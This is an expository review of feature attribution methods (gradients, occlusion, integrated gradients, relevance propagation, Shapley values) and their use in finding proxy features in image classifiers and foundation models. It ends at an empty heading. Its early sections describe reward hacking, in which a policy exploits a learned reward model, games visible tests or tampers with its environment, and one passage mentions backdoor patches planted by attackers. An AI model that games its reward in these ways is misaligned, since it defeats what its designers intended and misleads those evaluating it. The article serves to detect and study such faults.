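# Using feature attribution to detect proxy features and reward hacking in AI models

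## Proxies, reward hacking and how attribution scores are computed

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. Some methods also score internal features, which are directions in a network's activations that represent recognisable concepts. The scores for an image or text can be drawn over it in colour to make a heat map.

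Developers and auditors use these methods to check whether a model relies on the information its designers intended. Sometimes it relies instead on a proxy feature, something that correlates with what the designers want. A watermark on an X-ray is a proxy feature if a network uses it to predict disease. Many authors call proxy features shortcuts or spurious features.

### Why good test scores are not enough

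Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training. These normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so a proxy is usually just as reliable in both, and the test does not reveal that the model depends on it. The fault appears later, when the model is used in conditions where the correlation no longer holds.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two neural networks of identical design that learn to drive by copying a human driver. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on the moment the driver brakes. Both networks reproduce the human's recorded actions with little error, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the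 light is on. In the recordings the human's foot kept light and braking together. Once A is in charge, the light stays dark until A brakes, and A does not brake until the light comes on.

The dashboard is a thought experiment, but the same paper reproduces measurements from a driving simulator that fit it. Wang and colleagues had trained two networks to imitate driving, one with a record of the car's own past positions and one without. The network with the record did better on held-out demonstrations, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, it covered about half the distance, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Results varied widely between runs, especially for collisions, but the network with the record did worse on every driving measure. de Haan and colleagues got a similar reversal in the video game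 Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The network that could see it had a lower error on held-out data but scored lower in play, so in both cases a developer who chose by test results would have picked the worse network.

The problem is still open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists versions of it in driving and robot manipulation, including policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and policies that repeat their previous action. So far, each version has needed either its own remedy or a general but labor-intensive one, which is to ask a human expert for corrections while the system runs. More data doesn't always help. In the system that paper studies, part of the network can reproduce one term of its target exactly by copying its input, so the shortcut solves the training problem perfectly no matter how many demonstrations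 the developers add.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Networks A and B are policies, the models that act or answer. In reinforcement learning, developers train a policy by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. For tasks such as driving or giving helpful answers, nobody can write a formula for the reward, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human or expert approval. They then use its score to train the policy.

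*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applies the brake light example to a learned reward instead of a policy. In its hypothetical, a learner watches a human drive, sees the indicator come on whenever the human brakes, and learns to give positive reward to braking when the indicator is on. The light doesn't cause the human to brake, so the learned function rewards something that only accompanied good driving in the demonstrations. Because the light comes on whenever the pedal is pressed, a policy could get this reward by braking on an empty road. If it found another way to switch the light on, it might not need to brake at all.

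A policy that did so would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the specified reward without doing what the designers wanted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, uses the term for exploiting a learned reward, gaming the test cases a policy can see, tampering with the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Proxy features matter most when a policy exploits a learned reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that a language model policy learns to exploit imperfections in the reward model's approximation of human preferences and can earn high reward with incoherent or undesirable text. According to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), the usual cause is a reward model that relies on features correlated with reward instead of on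 quality. Collecting more human judgements may not fix the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learned rewards picked up the wrong causes even when people had supplied many pairwise comparisons.

An investigator can therefore ask whether the proxy increases the reward and whether the policy acts on it. Either can be true without the other. Network A depends on the brake light although no reward model was used to train it. Conversely, a reward model may reward a feature that the policy cannot influence or never discovers, in which case the fault never shows in behaviour. Michaud and colleagues stress that a reward model's output can change greatly without changing the best policy. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes all the scores but none of the decisions, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and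 second-best states may be a tiny numerical change that redirects the policy entirely. In some of their experiments on learned reward functions, the output shifted a great deal and a policy trained on it still did well.

They nevertheless recommend inspecting the reward directly. When a policy behaves badly, one cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the reward was wrong or training failed to optimise a good reward. Auditors can also check the reward before anyone trains or deploys a policy. They also conjecture that objectives may stay simple while the means of reaching them grow complicated. They support this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn but can predict that the car will arrive there. The conjecture is plausible for the objective itself. It is less reassuring for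 the reward models behind today's language models, which are also large neural networks and may compute a simple objective in an obscure way.

### Gradients and occlusion

A very small reward model makes it easier to see what the attribution methods compute. Suppose it scores answers to questions by the rule

$$r = 2c + 0.01L,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $L$ is its length in words. Answer A is correct and has 200 words, so it earns 2 + 2 = 4. Answer B is wrong and has 500 words, and it earns 0 + 5 = 5. The wrong answer wins on length, which is the proxy feature here. With a real reward model the rule would be hidden in millions or billions of weights, and the investigator would have only the scores to go on.

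The oldest method, and the one that takes the least computation, uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear image classifier, in which each pixel has a fixed weight whose size measures the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and that function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes all of them. To draw a map of pixel importance, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, the largest of these values across the colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel on the map would alter the score a lot.

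In the small reward model, the gradient is 2 for correctness and 0.01 for length. These figures depend on the units used, so they are poor measures of importance. They suggest that correctness matters two hundred times as much as length, which doesn't explain why B beat A. If the developer records length in thousands of words, the gradient for length becomes 10 and length seems to matter five times as much as correctness, although the answers and their rewards haven't changed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a requirement that rules this out, called affine scale invariance. If someone shifts or stretches a feature's scale and adjusts the model to match, the attributions should stay the same. Raw gradients don't meet this requirement. They also give A and B identical explanations, because they don't depend on the length of either answer.

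Gradients can also understate a feature's influence when a model's output levels off. Suppose the reward model gave points for length only up to 300 words. B would then score 3, all of it from length, but at 500 words, adding or removing one word would not change the score, so the gradient for length would be zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes this as saturation, a gradient near zero despite strong influence. It is common in neural networks, where confidence in a clear case often levels off well before all the evidence for it has been counted.

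Occlusion hides part of the input and records how the output changes, so it needs no derivatives. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across an image and recording the classifier's output at each position. For a picture of a dog with a ball, the top label was "pomeranian" with the square in most places. When the square covered the dog's face but left the ball in view, the label became "tennis ball". Michaud and colleagues instead blurred each region in turn, which removes information about exactly where an object is without adding a foreign shape to the image. They found occlusion better suited to large images, where a reward may depend on a whole block of pixels but hardly at all on any single one, and gradients better suited to inputs whose dimensions are largely independent.

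Occluding a numeric feature such as length means replacing it with another number. If B's 500 words are replaced with a reference value of 100, the reward falls from 5 to 1, and length gets a score of 4. If the reward for length is capped at 300 words, the reward falls from 3 to 1 and length gets a score of 2, so occlusion still detects the influence that the gradient missed.

Occlusion can give misleading scores because an image with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data. As Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the network's output may then drop only because the image is unfamiliar. Occlusion can also miss information that appears twice. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing just one doesn't change it, so both features receive an attribution score of zero.

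### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to keep the convenience of gradients and get past saturation. The method needs a baseline, a reference input against which it measures contributions. For images they suggest a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. The computation moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, collects the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average gradient for each feature by the distance that feature has travelled:

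$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the model, $i$ is the feature's index, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at equally spaced points along the line, averaging the gradients, and multiplying the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 percent of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system whose output was more strongly nonlinear.

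The capped reward shows how this method handles saturation. Suppose the baseline is a wrong answer of 100 words and the input is B, which has 500. The gradient for length is 0.01 on the first half of the line, from 100 to 300 words, and zero on the second half, so it averages 0.005. Multiplying that average by the 400 words between baseline and input gives 2, which is how much the capped reward rises from the baseline (1) to B (3).

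That agreement holds in general. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, the property that attribution scores sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the output. It also provides a check on the arithmetic, because if the scores do not add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the program has taken too few steps. When the baseline is a distribution of inputs instead of a single one, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines completeness with the average output over that distribution in place of $F(x')$.

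Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the correct total, but an individual score may not answer the investigator's question. For instance, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that when a method is both complete and linear (their second condition, which concerns models without interactions between features), a score of zero does not in general imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

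### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up the output, but works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the output itself. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection, and $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, then

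$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

A neuron with relevance 6 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes down 4.5 and 1.5. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores sum to the output. For the uncapped reward model, answer A gets 2 for correctness and 2 for length, which add up to its reward of 4. Answer B gets 0 and 5.

The formula has an implicit baseline. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) note that layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to the DeepLIFT method with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. In the example, this amounts to comparing each answer with a wrong answer that contains no words.

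Many different sets of scores can also satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues define their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, as a set of constraints, and they show that a rule for a linear classifier can meet them while giving every input the same sign as the output. Under that rule, evidence against a horse in the picture would count towards "horse" whenever the classifier's overall output was "horse". They reject the rule as unrealistic and prefer rules that keep contrary evidence negative. Sundararajan and colleagues object that layer-wise relevance propagation can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function by different internal routes. This is a defect for someone who only wants to know how inputs affect outputs, because they cannot tell which of the two explanations to trust.

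### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To apply it to a model, one starts with no features known, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output changes when each arrives. The change may depend on which features are already present, so a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which features could be added. With $N$ the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present,

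$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Shapley values satisfy completeness because, in every order, the changes add up to the difference between the model's output with all features known and its output with none known.

In the small reward model, the order makes no difference. Length adds 0.01 per word whether or not the answer is correct, so Shapley values and integrated gradients are the same for any given baseline. They can differ when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give the first number all the credit because it is always the smaller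 along the straight line from baseline to input. In the Shapley calculation, whichever number is changed second raises the output, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right. When two features are interchangeable and either is enough on its own, the Shapley value has an advantage over occlusion because it gives each feature half the credit, while occlusion gives them none.

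Theorems support both Shapley values and integrated gradients. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that account for the full output, give nothing to absent features, and never lower a feature's score when a change to the model raises that feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients are the only method based on a single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The theorems are compatible because they start from different requirements, but neither establishes which requirements suit the search for proxies.

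The choice of method often depends on how much computation it requires. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and no computer can run through every possible order of them. Programs instead sample some of the orders, group the pixels into patches, or solve a weighted regression that Lundberg and Lee showed to be equivalent.

The formula also doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. One convention replaces missing features with values from a baseline, and another averages the output over all inputs that share the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two conventions agree only when the features are statistically independent, and proxies are by definition correlated with something else. Suppose a reward model ignored length and gave a reward of $r = 2c$, in a collection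 where long answers happened to be correct more often. Under the averaging convention, learning that an answer is long raises the expected reward, so length gets credit and an auditor would report a proxy that the model does not use. The baseline convention correctly gives length a score of zero. Lundberg and Lee define their scores, SHAP values, by the averaging convention, but then suggest assuming that features are independent to make the calculation feasible. With that assumption, the method fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, which is better for this purpose.

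### The choice of baseline

For a linear model, integrated gradients and Shapley values both compute a feature's score as its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. This rule gives the following scores for answers A (correct, 200 words) and B (wrong, 500 words).

| Baseline answer | A: correctness | A: length | A: total | B: correctness | B: length | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
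| Wrong, 100 words (reward 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong, 500 words (reward 5) | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer A itself (reward 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Completeness holds in every row. When the baseline is a short wrong answer, all of B's advantage comes from length, and an auditor would see the proxy at once. When the baseline is a wrong answer of 500 words, length does not appear in B's explanation. The reward model still adds 0.01 for every word, but B has exactly as many words as the baseline, and the method only accounts for differences. The last row compares B with A and explains most directly why the wrong answer won. B lost 2 for its error and gained 3 for its extra words.

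These rows are all correct, but for different questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* lists as an advantage of an explicit baseline that it makes the user's question clear. Users often accept a default baseline without noticing that it determines the question. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero, which would be fatal. With the customary baseline of all zeros, blood sugar contributes nothing to the explanation of the patient's high risk, because the reading equals the baseline. Likewise, with a black baseline image, black pixels receive no attribution, even when they make up the object that the network has recognised.

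Averaging over several baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. If the auditor uses wrong answers of 100 and 500 words equally, length scores 4 for B with one baseline and 0 with the other, for an average of 2. The auditor must still choose which baselines to average over. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several such remedies and describes them as mitigating the dependence on the baseline. For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that there is rarely a neutral reference point, so switching between zero, the mean and the median can change the attributions fundamentally. Quality measures may not help the auditor choose a baseline either. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) tried two baselines on two physics datasets and found no meaningful difference in how faithful the scores were to the model, but it cautions that attribution maps made with different baselines need not correlate.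 It recommends reporting the baseline together with the attribution.

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey identify five choices behind attribution methods: the baseline, what counts as an absent feature, which path leads from baseline to input, which altered inputs the method samples, and what quantity it conserves as it works back through a network. These choices have large effects. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An investigator who runs only one method therefore learns what that method ranks highly under its particular settings, and another method might rank a different feature first.

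### Testing a suspicion with an edit

Because of this uncertainty, most successful detections of proxies combine a heat map with a confirming edit. The investigator uses the map to form a hypothesis about what the model relies on, then changes or removes the suspected proxy to see whether the output changes. Michaud and colleagues recommend using heat maps to generate hypotheses and hand-made inputs, which take longer to construct, to test them.

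Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give a good example of the procedure in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Their heat maps for an image classifier's "horse" predictions were brightest in the lower left corner, where some of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a second network, whose heat map had highlighted the horse and rider, so it is unlikely that damage to the picture caused the first classifier's response. The heat maps drew attention to the tags, which had gone unnoticed in the collection of 9,963 images.

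Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing attribution with a causal effect, which is the change in a prediction when someone intervenes on a feature from outside. The confirming edit is such an intervention, so it provides causal evidence that the scores lack. In the small reward model, cutting B to 100 words while leaving it wrong lowers its reward from 5 to 1, and padding A to 500 words raises its reward from 4 to 7. In real text, shortening an answer may remove a correct step or a useful caveat along with the surplus words, and then a drop in reward does not show that length was responsible. The investigator has to hold quality fixed, or make an edit of similar size where the heat map is blank and compare the two drops.

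An edit also tests only the model that receives it. The investigator can test whether the driving reward model rewards the brake light itself by giving it a scene with the light on and no reason to brake, then checking the score. To test whether the policy acts on the light, the investigator covers the light in the policy's input and checks whether the car still stops for a pedestrian.

Confirming edits protect better against false alarms than against omissions. If a heat map wrongly marks a feature as important, editing that feature changes nothing, and the auditor can rule it out. But if the map leaves out a feature that matters, nobody thinks to edit it. An auditor who explained answer B against the 500-word baseline would find a score of zero for length and have no reason to try shortening the answer. Michaud and colleagues warn that their own methods can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed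 to, and may give users a false sense of security.

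## Proxies discovered in image classifiers and foundation models

Researchers often call a model that succeeds through a proxy feature a Clever Hans predictor. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to its questioners' body language. Most well-documented examples in machine learning are image classifiers, because an investigator can see a proxy in a heat map and edit it with ordinary image software.

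### From single heat maps to clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers. The one they found relying on a source tag to recognise horses used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The other was a deep neural network. Both had excellent accuracy on the test images. Lapuschkin and colleagues predict that the Fisher vector classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. That may be too strong, since only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag and the classifier must have used other evidence for the rest.

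They found the tag by looking at individual heat maps, which is slow and depends on picking the right images. They therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heat maps for a whole class into groups so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. It sorts heat maps rather than photographs because a model can use the same tag to label two photographs that look quite different.

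The program first computes a heat map for every image in the class with layer-wise relevance propagation and shrinks the maps to a common size. It then measures how similar they are to each other. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one common formula for the similarity of heat maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

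where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The program keeps the similarities between near neighbours and sets the rest to zero. With $S$ the matrix of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums, it then computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S.$$

If the heat maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups have weak links between them, so the first few eigenvalues are close to zero and are followed by a jump, called an eigengap. The position of the jump suggests how many groups there are. The eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues give each heat map a few new coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm uses to group the maps. A person then looks at each cluster and judges whether the classifier should use the highlighted features.

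The analysis produced four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The heat maps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted wooden hurdles and other things found around horse riding. The remaining two clusters highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

The analysis also found a proxy in the deep network, which did not rely on the source tag. This network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly uniform blue. The aeroplane class had large eigengaps, and the heat maps in one cluster highlighted the padding. Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this proxy. Inspecting the original photographs would not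 have revealed it either, because they did not contain the padding.

### A thousand classes

The horse and aeroplane pictures come from a collection with 20 classes. ImageNet, a much larger collection that many developers use for training, has 1,000, too many to compare eigenvalues by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) automates this step with a separability score. For each class, the method clusters the heat maps in several ways, measures how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within each one, and averages the results. A high score suggests that the network reaches the same label in clearly different ways, so the class is worth inspecting.

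They also tested whether a simpler method, looking for outliers among the network's activations, would be enough. When they put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set, the outlier test did little better than chance at picking out the patched images. The same test worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled those pictures as aeroplanes, which is how an attacker would plant a backdoor. Images with a natural proxy don't stand out in the same way because they usually also contain real evidence for the label, whereas in a backdoored image the patch is the only evidence.

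On ImageNet, the clusters for VGG-16, a standard network, revealed a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks and two on pictures of cartons, one of them in Chinese characters. One cluster for stoles (a kind of shawl) highlighted the heads of shop mannequins, and one for laptops contained near-identical computer renderings of the same lid.

To check the score, Anders and colleagues looked by hand for proxies in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. A high score was a strong indicator of a proxy, but some of the lowest-scoring classes had proxies too. The score also does not distinguish proxies from legitimate features. For swimming trunks, the two most distinctive clusters contained good pictures of trunks, and only the third highlighted a suspicious feature, men's bare torsos.

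People can disagree about what counts as a proxy. Anders and colleagues count the cutting pattern in pictures of jigsaw puzzles as one, although the pattern is the only thing that makes many of those pictures jigsaw puzzles. Accuracy collapsed when they added the pattern to every test image, but a person might also call a picture of a panda with jigsaw cuts a jigsaw puzzle.

The garbage truck watermark gave the opposite result. It was bright in the heat maps, but adding it to every test image barely reduced accuracy. These findings are compatible because the edit tests whether the watermark can override the evidence for other objects, and a watermark too weak to do that may still raise the score of a real garbage truck. Still, the edit suggests that this proxy would do little harm in practice, which the heat maps alone could not have shown.

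### Pretrained models

Developers now usually build an image classifier on a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images. They train a small classifier on the model's representations, the lists of numbers it converts images into. If the representations emphasise a proxy, every classifier built on them may inherit it. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose scientists studied the problem, warns of this risk.

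A foundation model of this kind has no class score to explain. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, therefore explain why a model represents two images as similar. They measure similarity by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the products. Their method, BiLRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each of these numbers back to the pixels of both images, then combines the results:

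$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$, and $\otimes$ multiplies each pixel score from one image by each pixel score from the other. This gives a score for each pair of pixels, and the researchers sum these scores over pairs of patches. A high score means that the two patches together made the model's representations of the images more similar.

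They applied this to PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, in a setting that imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They combined two collections of X-rays. The older collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was taken before the disease existed. The other, hosted on GitHub, supplied all the COVID-19 cases and a smaller number of X-rays without COVID-19. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations reached 88.6 percent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the negative images from GitHub.

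The make-up of the test set explains how the overall figure could look so good. It had 70 positive images, all from GitHub, and 70 negative images, 45 of them from the NIH. A classifier that used only an image's source, labeling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative, would get all the positives and 45 of the 70 negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of about 82 percent. The trained classifier scored only a few points higher.

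When Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the high attribution scores fell on text-like annotations that appeared in both images. They conclude that the classifier inherited its reliance on text from PubMedCLIP, and that this reliance made it hard to separate positive from negative images within the GitHub collection. This is plausible, but any other feature that distinguished the two sources could have caused the same pattern of errors. The 40 percent false positive rate is also imprecise, because it is based on only 25 negative test images from GitHub, 10 of which were misclassified.

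Their evidence about CLIP is stronger. CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP derives, learned to match images from the internet with their captions. BiLRP traced the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner. The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and tested them on the same pictures with a logo added to each. They compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to recognise altered copies of the same image without using captions, and with a conventional network trained on labelled images. They also tested all four models on 16 kinds of fish, because the heat maps for fish pictures had highlighted people instead of the fish. For this test, they used only pictures that included people and balanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

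| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without text-responsive parts | 85.2 | 85.0 | not tested | not tested |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Conventional network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 points but barely affected the other models, so it cannot simply have made the trucks harder to see. When the researchers removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, the drop nearly disappeared. Editing the images and editing the model therefore both supported what the heat maps suggested. The conventional network's score fell by only 0.6 points, which is consistent with Anders and colleagues' finding that a watermark on garbage trucks had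 little effect on a network trained with labels.

The fish result is harder to interpret because pictures of people holding fish may be more difficult for any model. The conventional network lost 2 points on them, while Barlow Twins lost 7.5. If the pictures were about equally hard for both, difficulty alone doesn't explain the larger drop.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these proxies more to the training method than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption, so training strengthens the model's reliance on them. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture is usually enough to do that. If they are right, a developer has little reason to expect that adding photographs without changing the task will remove the proxy. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend correcting the foundation model itself,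 because otherwise each developer who builds on it has to find and fix the same fault.

### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many research groups used mixed X-ray collections like the one Kauffmann and colleagues built, and reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers collected the training data, which they describe as a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. Researchers had used the same approach to collect training data for detecting COVID-19 in CT scans and for other diseases.

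Training is partly random, so a single audited network might have been an unlucky exception. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built a network representative of those in dozens of studies, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of versions on thousands of X-rays. They saw performance drop on new datasets before they looked for the features responsible, so attribution helped explain a fault that an ordinary test had already exposed. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* notes that the team also used generative adversarial networks, which create artificial images, so their conclusions did not depend on heat maps alone.

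DeGrave and colleagues show that good results on data from another hospital do not guarantee that a system relies on medically relevant features. For example, if two hospitals mark or position their sickest patients' X-rays in the same way, a network that relies on the marks or positioning will do well at both.

The Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington where the team worked, warned that such shortcuts could cause diagnostic errors in clinics, but it is unclear whether they did. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis* reports evidence that several hospitals had deployed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The clearer problem was that the published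 accuracies overstated how well the systems would work in a new hospital.

### Using the clusters to correct a model

Once an auditor has found a proxy, the simplest remedy is to delete the images that contain it and train again, but this also throws away useful examples. Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is to add the proxy to images of every class and continue training, so that it no longer predicts any particular class. The other needs no further training. It finds a direction $v$ in the network's activations, of length 1, that separates images with the proxy from images without it, and then replaces each image's activations $x$ with

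$$h(x) = (I - vv^{\top})x + vv^{\top}z,$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the proxy. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers cannot use it. If the direction also carries legitimate information, the network loses that too.

Both methods require labels showing which images contain the proxy. The clusters from spectral relevance analysis can supply those labels, and Delzer and Bender tested how well this works. They used small training sets, mostly of 800 images, in which a proxy almost always agreed with the correct answer. In the most extreme version, the proxy disagreed with the correct answer in only 2 percent of each class, so the network had eight images per class from which to learn that the proxy was unreliable.

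The clusters gave nearly perfect labels when the proxy was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square. They did much worse when the network was supposed to sort photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling, and the proxy was the opacity of a watermark. Of the 30 unsmiling faces that the clusters marked as having a bold watermark, only a fifth had one. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the proxy was the person's gender, the clusters gave no usable labels and often matched background colour instead.

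Delzer and Bender already knew what the proxy was, and they got these results only after extensive tuning. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone without their prior knowledge could have reproduced the results. They also found that heat maps that looked sensible to a person did not necessarily give good clusters, and that poor-looking ones sometimes did.

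Correcting a network with inaccurate labels can lower its accuracy. One method continues training while penalising the network for sensitivity to the proxy's direction. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the proxy was follicle size, the method raised accuracy from 72.5 to 79.8 percent with true labels but lowered it to 68.8 percent with labels from the clusters. These figures average accuracy over the four combinations of class and proxy, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. On the coloured squares, however, the method did better with cluster labels (86.8 percent) than with true ones (79.6 percent). The two sets of labels were almost identical, so much of that difference is probably chance. The researchers had only two validation images for each rare combination, too few to choose settings reliably.

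The most consistent method in the comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which does not use clusters. It makes small, realistic changes to each image until the network's answer changes, then asks an expert whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the network was responding to a proxy, and the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. On one version of the blond hair task, where the clusters had failed to find the proxy, this method raised average accuracy from 76.2 to 87.2 percent. The expert in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data. In practice, a developer would need a person to check the images, as well as a good image generator.

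### Which proxies come to light

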